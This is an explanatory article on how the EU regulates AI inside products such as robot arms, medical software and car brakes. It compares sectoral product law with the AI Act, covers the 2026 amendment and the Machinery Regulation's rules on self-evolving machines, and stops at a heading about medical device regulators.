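# Regulating AI through product safety law or through a standalone AI law

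## What are the two ways of regulating AI inside a product?

Some regulated products now use artificial intelligence (AI) for safety tasks. A factory robot arm may use a trained model to recognise a person and stop before hitting them. Hospital software may use one to mark possible tumours on a scan, and a car may use one to decide when to brake. Governments had safety laws for machines, medical devices and cars decades before this software existed. They can leave the AI to those laws, or they can pass a general AI law that applies wherever the technology is used.

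A *sectoral regime* is safety law for one class of product, such as machinery, medical devices or vehicles. A *horizontal statute* sets rules for AI across all sectors. A leading example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. In July 2026, EU legislators moved machinery from one arrangement to the other, and they are now deciding which should apply to medical devices.

Both kinds of law assume that a product will behave in use much as it did when it was assessed, but AI makes that assumption less reliable.

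### How EU product law works

The EU's method goes back to *Cassis de Dijon*, a 1979 case in which the Court of Justice held that a member state must in principle admit goods lawfully sold in another, and may keep them out only for failing "essential requirements". Ministers turned that idea into a way of writing laws in May 1985, as the European Commission explains in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). Legislators would set only the results that a product must achieve, and technical bodies would work out the details.

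In 2008 the EU turned the technique into a common template. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists 30 acts that follow it, including the AI Act and laws on toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. So the EU's horizontal AI statute is itself built as product law. The procedure is largely agreed, and much of the dispute between the two approaches is about which law should contain the AI rules and who should apply them.

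For the robot arm, product safety law starts with *essential requirements*, the results that the maker must achieve. Under the EU's machinery directive, for instance, a fault in a control system's software must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker decides how to prevent that.

The engineering detail comes from *harmonised standards*, which three European organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) draw up. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities start by assuming the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Makers don't have to use the standards. According to *Conformity assessment*, a European Union guide for businesses, they can use national standards, international standards or their own specifications instead, but must then give a fuller explanation in the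 technical file. In practice, a maker who departs from the standards usually has to bring in an outside assessor as well.

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure by which the maker shows, before sale, that a product meets the law. Legislators choose the procedure for each sector from a common set, which ranges from the maker checking its own production to an outsider examining the design and the maker's whole system of quality control. According to the European Commission's guidance for manufacturers, the maker cannot check safety alone where products present higher risks. A *notified body*, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the task, must also take part. In most cases it examines the maker's quality management and the design. On another route it examines a specimen of the product type, and the finished products must match that specimen. This route suits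 pressure valves, but it is less clear how it applies to a robot arm whose software may change within months.

Whoever did the checking, the maker then signs an *EU declaration of conformity*, taking sole responsibility for the product. The maker may affix the CE mark only after signing, with the notified body's number beside it if one took part. The mark is the maker's own statement, though shoppers sometimes read it as a government seal of approval. For many products, no outsider has looked at the evidence behind it before sale.

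Once the product is on sale, national *market surveillance* authorities take over. They can order a maker to correct a product, withdraw it from sale or recall it from users, but they check very little of what people buy. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports checks on 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. That comes to some 46,000 products in a union of about 450 million people. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 in 2022, as the number of small parcels from online shops grew rapidly. These figures cover goods of every kind, and cheap online imports account for much of the trouble, so they are a poor guide to how closely an authority would watch a surgical robot. They do show how much the system relies on makers to get products right before sale.

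The law attaches most of its consequences to the *placing on the market*, the moment when a maker or importer first supplies an individual product in the EU. The European Commission's Blue Guide calls this "the most decisive point in time". Each unit must meet the rules in force on that day, so two identical robot arms can fall under different rules if the maker sold one a month after the other.

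The Commission also maintains there that the 2008 reform gave equal weight to enforcement over a product's whole life. But its own later evaluation, as Ashton summarises it, found in November 2022 that the framework still focuses on the first sale, and that authorities might need to assess compliance again after recycling or repair. The evaluators had in mind products like refurbished washing machines, though the point applies at least as well to software. If someone alters a product enough (a *substantial modification*), existing law treats it as new and the assessment starts over, so it matters a great deal which changes count as substantial.

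Vehicles reach the market by other routes. The EU uses *type approval* for cars, which means a public authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the maker declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards and needs no prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, acts only afterwards, through tests, investigations and recalls. CE marking lies between these two systems. For a low-risk product, it works much like self-certification. For a high-risk product, the notified body can block the sale by refusing a certificate. This power is close to that of an approval authority, though the notified body is often a private company and the maker pays for its work.

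### Three ways to combine the two kinds of law

If safety law already covers the robot arm, there should be a reason to apply a general AI law to it too. The European Commission argues in *AI Act* that existing law gives some protection but is insufficient for the particular problems of AI, noting that often nobody can find out why a system reached a decision. Its examples of this problem, a job application and a claim for public benefits, do not concern product safety, but it does list AI in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses.

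*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes the case for products in particular more clearly. It lists the risks that legislators consider specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, openness to attack, and lack of transparency. Some of these are plainly safety risks. For example, a model that recognises people in dark clothing less reliably than people in bright clothing is a hazard beside a robot arm. Lawmakers had little reason to address this in traditional machinery rules, with their guards and emergency stops.

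The argument against applying both laws is that a maker may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one machine, and perhaps meet two sets of standards that don't quite agree. In one recital (a numbered paragraph of reasons at the head of an EU law) of the same amending law, the legislators say that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it. Five recitals later, they accept that applying the AI Act and the machinery regulation together "might lead to overlaps". Three arrangements are possible between these two positions.

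The simplest way is to rely on sectoral law alone. The maker of the robot arm follows machinery law and treats the model as one more component whose failure it must guard against. The United States largely regulates AI in medical devices and cars this way. The EU does something close to this when the AI has no safety role. The AI Act reserves its most extensive duties for *high-risk AI systems*, and an AI part of a product can enter that class only if it is a *safety component*, meaning a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The 2026 amendment clarifies that assisting users, improving performance or adding convenience is not in itself a safety function. A model that only reduces the arm's electricity use would therefore normally stay outside the high-risk class, and machinery law would cover any remaining danger.

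Both laws can also apply directly and at the same time. *Section A* of Annex I to the AI Act lists the sectoral laws that apply alongside it in this way, including medical device law. If tumour-marking software falls in the high-risk class, its maker will have to comply with both device law and the AI Act, but it may include its checks for AI risks in its existing risk and quality management. To reduce the overlap, the Commission must adopt *delegated acts*, which are binding rules made under a power that an EU law gives it, by August 2027. These must limit particular AI Act duties where the sectoral law already protects people at least as well.

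The other way is to copy the general AI requirements into the sectoral law, so that the maker finds them there. Section B of the same annex lists the laws that work this way, and the machinery regulation joined the list in July 2026. Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, mainly those on classification and real-world testing and the Act's final provisions. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

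How closely a sector's rules must copy the AI Act varies, from near transcription to a duty to take the Act into account. For machinery, the legislators asked for a level of protection "consistent with" that of the AI Act. For civil aviation, which is also in Section B, they gave the Commission much more freedom. It must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules, while considering the sector's technical peculiarities and not interfering with its existing authorities. Nobody can judge the result for machinery until the Commission has written the text. There is also no experience of the alternative to compare it with, because the high-risk duties for Section A products also start only on 2 August 2028.

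### How a product's behaviour can change after certification

Under any of these arrangements, somebody assesses the product before it is sold. This order causes few problems for a steel guard, because engineers can predict how it will wear and corrode. Software that contains a trained model can change its behavior in at least four ways, which differ in who causes the change and whether the maker knows about it.

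The most familiar kind of change is an update. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and in a *locked model* they stay the same until the maker releases a new version. Suppose the maker of the tumour-marking software retrains its model on scans from more hospitals and sends version 2 to every customer. This kind of change is the easiest to regulate, because the maker chooses when to release the new version and can test it first. But version 2 may find more tumours overall and still miss some of a kind that version 1 caught, so some patients could be less safe even if the average score improves.

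An *adaptive system* keeps learning while people use it. For example, a robot arm might use the false alarms on its own production line to adjust the distance at which it slows down for a person. After six months, two arms of the same model in different factories could be slowing down at different distances, and neither might match the specimen that the notified body examined. There is no release date that would naturally prompt a new test. The maker can limit how far the learning can go, and an assessor can at least examine those limits.

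Sometimes the change comes from another company. For example, software that sorts emergency patients by urgency might rely on a language model that a supplier runs on its own servers. If the supplier replaces that model with a newer one, the new model may well be better at most things, but some patients will get a different place in the queue even though the software's maker has not changed its own code. EU product law holds the maker of a finished product responsible for all of it, including bought-in parts. That rule developed around parts that do not change after installation, whereas the maker of the sorting software may learn from a notice or a complaint that the model has been replaced.

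Finally, a model's performance can change even when the model does not. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner whose images have a different contrast, and the locked tumour-marking model, which worked well on the old images, begins to miss tumours. This is called *drift*, a change in performance because the data or surroundings differ from those on which the maker tested the system. Drift is hard to address through a law that regulates modifications, because nobody has modified the product. It can go unnoticed for a long time unless someone collects data on how the software performs in use and compares them with the original results.

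Locking a model prevents it from learning in use but does not prevent drift. A maker also gains little from locking its own software if a supplier can still replace the model that software relies on.

Products that change in these ways after certification raise the legal question of whether a sectoral regime, a horizontal statute or some combination of them deals with such products better. They also raise the question of how much an assessment before sale can verify about a trained model's behaviour. If it can verify little, the kind of law matters less than what makers and authorities do once the product is in use.

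## What does the EU AI Act ask of AI inside a product?

The AI Act sets its most extensive duties for high-risk AI systems, so a maker must first work out whether its system is high-risk. For AI in products, that depends on Article 6(1), which legislators adjusted in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amended Act with additions and deletions marked.

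### The test for high-risk AI in a product

Under Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. First, the AI must be either a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or such a product itself. The person detector in a robot arm is a safety component. Software that checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease is itself a medical device, even without any hardware. Second, the sectoral law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, meaning that someone other than the maker must take part in the assessment. The AI Act therefore relies on each sector's existing ranking of dangerous products instead of creating its own.

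AI can be high-risk however it reaches the customer, including as a software update, an add-on or a remote service, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the July amendment, but most of its reasoning on products still fits the amended text.

Until July 2026, the Act's definition of a safety component used the term "safety function" without explaining it. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, tied the term to the system's intended purpose. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not count as safety components. Recital 7 also excludes systems meant solely for service efficiency, automation, or quality control unrelated to safety.

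This narrows the class less than the list of exclusions suggests. A new paragraph 1a in Article 6 excludes AI that serves only the non-safety side of those functions, but paragraph 1b restores any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's draft gives the example of an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The system has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a larger bill. A maker can choose how to describe its system's purpose, but it has much less control over the effects of a failure.

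The change may matter more for property. The definition still covers failures that endanger property, whereas paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. For example, a fault in an AI system that saves energy in an industrial freezer could spoil the stock without hurting anyone. Such a system now seems to fall outside the class, though the two provisions are hard to reconcile and a court could read them differently.

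Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that narrowing the wording any further could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class. Under the present wording, a system that brakes to avoid hitting a person qualifies on two separate grounds, because it has a safety purpose and because its failure endangers people.

The condition about outside assessment is harder to apply under sectoral laws that normally require a notified body but let the maker assess the product alone if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission's draft treats such a product as high-risk whichever route the maker takes, because otherwise makers could choose their own risk class. Under the amending law, high-risk status does not by itself oblige a maker to use a notified body if the sectoral law lets it do without one. A new paragraph 1c also excludes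 products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### What the maker must produce

Suppose a company sells the retinal software to eye clinics, and the software meets both conditions. Medical device law is in Section A, so the AI Act's requirements will apply to the company directly. Under Article 8, the company must meet all of them, taking into account the system's purpose and the state of the art.

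The company starts by setting up a *risk management system* under Article 9 during development, and keeps revising it for as long as the software is in use. The company lists the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a clinic running the software on children when it was trained on adults. It removes what risks it can through design, adds controls for those that are left, and gives users information or training about the rest, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Before sale, it must also test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance, such as finding 90% of the cases that specialists found. The Act sets no such figure, so each company chooses and defends its own, and two competing products could both comply while missing disease at quite different rates.

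Article 10 covers the data for training, validation and testing. The company has to record where its images came from, who labelled them and how, what it assumed they represent, and which biases or gaps it found. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place of use. If all the images came from one type of camera in Dutch hospitals, the company will struggle to show that they suit Portuguese clinics that use another type. The company may process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnic origin, to look for bias, but only under strict safeguards and if no other data would work.

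Article 11 requires *technical documentation*, the file that an assessor reads. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's version, architecture and main design choices, what the software optimises for, the training data, and any ready-made models from other companies. The company also describes any later changes it has already planned. It must finish the file before the first sale, keep it up to date, and hold it for authorities for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

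Under Article 12, the software must be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot dangerous situations and monitor its performance. The company must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for some biometric identification systems, so makers of other products have to decide which events are relevant. A log of images and results would show that the software had missed a patient's disease, but it might not help explain why.

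The instructions for use (Article 13) must include the software's accuracy and the circumstances known to reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the software works for particular groups of patients and what kind of images it needs. This is the most practical protection against drift on the list, because a clinic that knows which cameras the company tested has a reason to ask questions before it buys a different one.

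Article 14 requires *human oversight*. The company must design the software so that a doctor can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, overrule it, stop it, and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. These demands suit a retinal photograph, which a doctor can look at for as long as necessary, much better than an emergency brake, because nobody can review a decision that takes half a second. The Act requires the measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so oversight of very fast systems may consist only of a warning light, regular checks and an off switch.

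Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance on all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Drift is therefore a legal problem for the maker as well as a technical one, although the Act does not specify how far accuracy may fall before the software stops complying. If the software keeps learning in use, the maker must guard against *feedback loops*, in which a system's output distorts what it learns next. For instance, retinal software might learn from diagnoses that doctors made after seeing its suggestions, and so reinforce its own mistakes. The maker must also protect the system against attacks such as tampering with the training data or feeding it images designed to cause errors. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity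 requirements to the extent that its declaration under that law covers them.

In addition to these requirements for the individual AI system, Article 17 requires the company to have a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling, record-keeping and changes to the product. The procedures must name who in management is responsible and cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A small company may use simpler procedures than a large one, provided that its products are no less safe.

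The Act also deals with suppliers, whose changes to a model can alter a finished product. If the company builds its software on another firm's model, Article 25 requires a written agreement between them on the information, technical access and help that the company needs to comply. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The article does not mention advance notice of a new model version, so a careful company would write that into the contract.

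### Section A and Section B

Annex I lists the sectoral laws in two sections, and a law's section determines which of these duties bind a maker directly. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts, pressure equipment, radio equipment and gas appliances. Section B includes those on cars, tractors, trains, marine equipment and civil aviation. The division used to depend on how the laws were written, with laws that follow the EU's common product template in Section A and laws that use older or different systems in Section B. Machinery law also follows the template but has moved to Section B, so the division now partly reflects a political choice.

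All the requirements above apply to a Section A product, but legislators have tried to avoid doubling the maker's work by providing for a single assessment under Article 43(3). The maker of the retinal software follows the procedure in medical device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of it, along with the quality management system. A notified body for medical devices can do this before it is designated under the AI Act if its existing designation already covered certain points, but it must apply for the AI Act designation by 28 January 2028.

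A sectoral law may let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a maker may use that option only if it has also followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every requirement in Articles 8 to 15. If even one requirement is not covered, the maker needs a notified body.

Three other provisions let the maker combine its paperwork: Article 8(2) for tests, reports and documentation, Article 9(10) for risk management and Article 17(3) for the quality system. This saves duplication but doesn't reduce what the maker has to prove. For example, a device company whose risk file covers only physical harm to patients will have to add risks to fundamental rights. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on using the three provisions.

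Only delegated acts can reduce a maker's duties, and the Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2027 under the new Article 2(13). They may limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, as long as overall protection does not fall, and must specify which AI systems and which duties they affect. Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and can take three more. If the institutions use all this time, a maker might not know its final duties until early 2028, a few months before they start. For medical devices, the duties most likely to be limited are risk and quality management, since device law already requires both. It will be harder to find an equivalent for the detailed rules on training data.

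For high-risk AI in Section B products, the amended Article 2(2) leaves in force only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112. Under Article 60a, member states may let makers test these systems in real conditions before sale. Most of Articles 102 to 112 set out what the Commission must consider when it writes sectoral rules. The articles on *regulatory sandboxes*, in which companies can develop AI under an authority's supervision, apply only once the sectoral law has incorporated the AI requirements. An AI system in a Section B product can therefore be legally high-risk, yet its maker has no duties under Articles 9 to 15 until the sectoral law imposes them.

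### When the duties start

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Legislators delayed the rules because standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

Some software falls into both groups. For example, a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency is listed in Annex III and may also be a medical device. Under the 2026 amendment, the maker of software in both groups follows the device procedure, but the amendment sets no special date for such software. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies, because a use listed in Annex III is enough to make a system high-risk.

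Under Article 111(2), a system that was on the market before the duties start has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the amending law, a type and model counts as on the market once its first unit is. A company that sells one copy of its retinal software in July 2028 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

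This rule spares makers from re-certifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to release a product early and then leave it unchanged. A company may take on the full set of duties by retraining its model on better data, but not by letting an older model drift. How large a change must be to trigger those duties is closely related to what counts as a substantial modification, for which the Act has separate rules.

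### Three products under the amended text

The table shows how the requirements reach three kinds of product, assuming that each meets both conditions of Article 6(1).

| | Retinal image analyser | Person detection on a forklift | Emergency braking in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI is | The product itself | Safety component | Safety component |
| List in Annex I | Section A | Section B | Section B |
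| Articles 8 to 15 | Apply directly | Must be reflected in machinery law | Commission takes them into account in new vehicle rules |
| Article 17 | Applies directly | Must be reflected in machinery law | Not carried over |
| Start | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 | No date set |

The retinal analyser is the simplest of the three because the software is itself a product. Nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component, only whether it needs outside assessment. According to MedDeviceGuide, a guide for the device industry, devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need assessment by a notified body, while makers can certify most class I devices themselves. Software that helps doctors make a diagnosis generally belongs in class IIa or above, so the analyser would be high-risk.

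The guide goes too far when it calls any device in those higher classes that contains AI "automatically high-risk". As the Commission's draft points out, AI that is only part of a product must also be a safety component to be high-risk. A model that only adjusts the brightness of a surgical robot's menu screen would not normally qualify.

Ståhl and Romani imagine an accident in which a forklift driver relies on an AI system to brake if someone steps in front of the truck. A colleague walks out from behind some boxes, but the system does not recognise them and the truck does not brake. Afterwards, there is no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Several AI Act duties address this directly, above all those on logs, representative data and declared accuracy.

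None of these duties binds the forklift's maker yet. The system has a clear safety purpose, and it is high-risk if it belongs to a category in Annex I to the machinery regulation for which that regulation provides for outside assessment. Even then, the duties will not apply until the Commission's delegated act on machinery does. Ståhl and Romani call the time until August 2028 a two-year limbo. Most of that wait comes from the general delay, because the duties would have started on the same day if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move adds the risk that the Commission's text will come late or be weaker.

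The amending law also leaves out the duties of whoever runs the warehouse. It requires the Commission to reflect Articles 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act in machinery law, but the list omits Article 26. That article requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses a high-risk system, to assign trained staff to oversee it and to stop using it if it becomes dangerous. It also requires employers to inform workers before introducing such a system. Employers still have duties under general workplace safety law, but a forklift driver will not get these protections from the AI Act.

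Emergency braking in a car serves much the same purpose as the forklift's system, and the two might use the same vision model. The braking system very probably counts as high-risk, because its failure could kill someone and the car needs type approval. But the carmaker has to satisfy only existing vehicle law until the Commission adopts new rules as the AI Act instructs. Article 107 of the Act requires the Commission to take Articles 8 to 15 into account when it adopts certain delegated acts under the EU's vehicle approval regulation. This requirement has applied since 27 July 2026, but it sets no deadline and, unlike the instruction for machinery, does not require equal protection. Article 109 gives a similar instruction for rules made under Article 11 of the EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation. That article concerns automated vehicles, so it may never affect the emergency brake of a car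 with a human driver.

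## How do machinery rules treat a machine whose behaviour evolves?

Until the Commission copies the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, makers of machines with AI mostly have to follow machinery law as it stands. From 20 January 2027, that means the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Legislators wanted a new law partly because a Commission review of AI, connected devices and robots in February 2020 had found gaps in the directive.

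### Which machines need an outside assessment

The maker of a machine normally assesses it alone. Annex I to the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. A notified body must always take part in assessing a Part A product. The maker of a Part B product, such as a chainsaw, may still assess it alone, but only by following harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that are specific to that category and cover every relevant requirement.

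AI has two entries in Part A. Point 5 covers safety components (in machinery law, parts sold separately) that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in. The European Union lists them because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and connect to networks, all of which might make harm more likely and more severe (Recital 54). Older entries, such as presses and saws, are listed because of what the machine does.

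For a robot arm with a built-in detector that learns, the notified body, an outside assessor, examines only the detector system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The maker assesses the rest of the arm, including the motors and gripper. If the maker buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, the arm needs no further outside assessment because of the detector. The maker may then be the only one to check that this particular arm can stop in the time the detector allows.

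The maker chooses whether the notified body carries out a type examination based on a specimen, approves the maker's whole quality system or checks every machine. A type-examination certificate lasts for at most five years, but the behaviour of a system that learns may change in that time.

### What Annex III requires

The essential requirements in Annex III start with the maker's risk assessment. It must cover the hazards that the maker can foresee, at the time of sale, from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour over its life. Recital 32 extends this to planned software updates. If a robot arm learns from false alarms when to slow down for a person, its maker has to work out in advance how much the distance at which it slows could change, and what would happen at the extremes.

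Annex III also requires the control system to prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or an operator makes the change, and even while the machine is learning. The safest design therefore has fixed limits. The arm might learn to slow down earlier than it did in the factory, but never later than at a minimum distance the maker has tested.

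Three more rules apply to the control systems of self-evolving machines that can operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. An arm that finds a quicker route to the parts bin may use it only inside the zone that the maker defined.
- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for one year after collection.
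- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, so that it stays safe. The regulation does not specify who should do this or how quickly.

Another log is compulsory for all safety software, whether or not it evolves. It covers interventions in the machine and each version of the safety software uploaded after the sale, and it must run for five years after the upload. The machine must also be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely. An investigator could therefore find out which version of a model a robot arm was running on the day of an accident.

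The one-year and five-year records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. In the forklift accident that Ståhl and Romani imagine, these provisions would give neither the driver nor a safety representative a right to see the data. One year is also short if a detector gets worse slowly and nobody notices until the second winter.

Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also respond to people appropriately, for example through words or gestures, and tell operators what it is about to do and why. A warning light can signal a movement, but explaining the reason is much harder when a neural network controls the machine. Annex III makes some allowance for this, since a maker need only get as close as possible to an objective that cannot be met with the state of the art.

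### Does a locked model count as self-evolving?

Article 3 of the regulation defines 38 terms, but not "self-evolving behaviour". The omission affects most AI products because the vast majority of AI systems stop learning once they are in use, as the certification company Intertek (2025) points out.

Recital 55, which comes closest to an answer, reserves outside assessment for self-evolving systems that use machine learning and excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A locked person detector fits the first half of that description because it can no longer learn, but it fits the second half poorly because it derived its rules from examples rather than having them programmed.

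Certifiers tend towards a broad reading. Intertek argues for a "capability-based" interpretation that considers more than when the learning takes place, so a model would not escape the category just because its training ended before the sale. Nemko Digital, part of another certification business, goes further and treats any machine as high-risk under Annex I if AI performs a safety function in it. Nemko's reading is hard to reconcile with Recital 55 and would make the word "self-evolving" redundant. Both companies are in an industry that benefits from more outside assessment.

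IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software, reports that industry representatives consider the meaning unsettled and expect the uncertainty to affect how companies design their software. Industry has also asked to postpone the notified-body assessments. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes any delay and finds Annex I clear, but it describes the category as machinery that uses AI "as a safety function", which is broader than the legal wording.

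The Commission has not settled the question either. Its draft guidelines on high-risk AI give the example of a vision system that stops a robot when it detects a person, but do not discuss whether such a system is self-evolving if it is locked. A separate guide to the Machinery Regulation is only partly finished. The Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, including one on the five-year log, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In October the drafters had still not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guide will not bind courts, because it has no legal force (minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026).

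The narrow reading, which excludes locked models, fits the text better. Annex III uses the same phrase for hazards that arise during a machine's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, and a locked model's behaviour is not intended to evolve. The argument for the broad reading is based on the purpose of the rules. Locked models also depend on data and are opaque, so much of the reasoning in Recital 54 applies to them. Because Annex III restricts learning so tightly, few makers are likely to sell a safety function that learns in use, and the narrow reading could therefore leave the two entries in Part A covering almost no products.

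The table shows who would have to assess a person detector under the narrow reading.

| | Learns in use | Locked |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Part A: a notified body takes part | Part B: a notified body takes part unless standards cover every requirement |
| Built in by the robot's maker | Part A: a notified body assesses the detector system | Not listed: the maker assesses it alone |

The bottom right cell follows from the wording of Part B, which lists devices that detect people but not machines with such devices built in. Industrial robots are not listed either. Under the AI Act, AI in a machine is high-risk only if machinery law provides for outside assessment, and the European Commission's draft guidelines accept a listing in either part of Annex I as sufficient. A locked detector that the robot's maker builds in seems to fall under neither part, so it would not be high-risk.

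### What the delegated act must add

The European Union's amending law of July 2026 requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk machinery AI to Annex III. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide that reproduces the new provisions, says the protection was moved rather than dropped. Annex III does not yet contain these requirements, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026.

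The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's Articles 8 to 15, Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring products after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

Some of the AI Act's requirements will be awkward to fit into Annex III of the machinery law. That law defines the annex's requirements as rules on the design and construction of products, whereas Articles 17, 72 and 73 of the AI Act govern how companies behave. For example, a maker's duty to report accidents to an authority cannot be built into a robot arm. The Commission's new power lets it amend only the annex, not the articles on makers' obligations, so it will have to express companies' duties as product requirements. It is also unclear how much of the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights can be included in a list of "health and safety requirements".

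Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the delegated act and can extend that period by two more. To be sure of meeting the 2 August 2028 deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by early April, which could leave makers four months or less to prepare for the final text.

Until the EU has equivalent standards for machinery, high-risk AI that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications is presumed to meet the requirements in Annex III that concern such systems. But the AI Act standards are also late. Following them probably does not exempt the maker of a Part B product from using a notified body either, because that exemption requires standards specific to the category of machine. Ståhl and Romani object more generally that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

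Older machinery standards will not make up for the lack of AI standards. The European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it was reviewing about 670 older standards for use under the new regulation, and that it would add restrictions where they fall short of new requirements such as those on AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk body, stresses that the essential requirements apply in full even without AI standards. In practice, makers have to work out for themselves how to show that their machines comply. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise makers to limit their liability by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology.

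### One robot in 2027 and in 2028

A collaborative robot is an arm that works beside people, often without a fence. Suppose one passes parts to a worker on an assembly line. The maker's own vision model slows the arm as the worker approaches, and adjusts the distance at which slowing begins after false alarms. The maker sells the first unit in March 2027.

Because the detector learns in use and performs a safety function, it belongs in Part A and a notified body must assess it. The maker shows that the learning cannot reduce the slowing distance below a tested minimum, and that the arm stays inside its movement space. The maker also sets up the one-year record of safety decisions and the five-year log of software versions, and gives technicians a way to restore the factory settings. It keeps the technical file for ten years, and must give authorities the source code or programming logic in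 that file if they need it to check compliance.

No rule in Annex III deals specifically with the images used to train the detector. If they show few people in dark clothing, the notified body may object that the detector is unsafe, but the maker has no separate duty to examine and document the data. The maker's duties after the sale are also light. It must test samples and keep a register of complaints only where the risks justify it. It must alert the authorities if it has reason to believe that the robot breaks the rules and endangers people, so it may not have to report an accident if it still considers the robot compliant.

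By October 2028, if the delegated act is on time and follows the AI Act closely, the maker will also have to record where its training images came from and whether they represent the people who work near the arm. It will have to state the detector's accuracy in the instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. It will need a quality management system even if it chose the type examination, a plan for monitoring the robots in use, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The limits on movement and learning will still come from machinery law. The AI Act requires makers to keep logs for only six months, so the one-year record may already meet the logging requirement.

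Robots sold in 2027 can stay as they are, but new units of the same model may need changes. The AI Act lets makers of Section A products continue to sell an unchanged model that was on the market before the duties began. The amending law has no matching exemption for new requirements in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. Unless the European Commission includes one in the delegated act, every robot sold after that act applies must comply, even if the design dates from 2027. The 2027 certificate might then need a supplement, a solution the Commission has already described for certificates under the old directive. In those cases, a notified body can limit its assessment to the new AI or cybersecurity requirements.

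If the maker instead locks the same vision model before sale, under the narrow reading it could self-certify the robot in 2027 without the one-year record. The 2028 additions would not apply either, because the detector would not be high-risk. The Commission could change this without new legislation by adding categories to Annex I through a delegated act.

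## How do medical device regulators approve future changes in advance?

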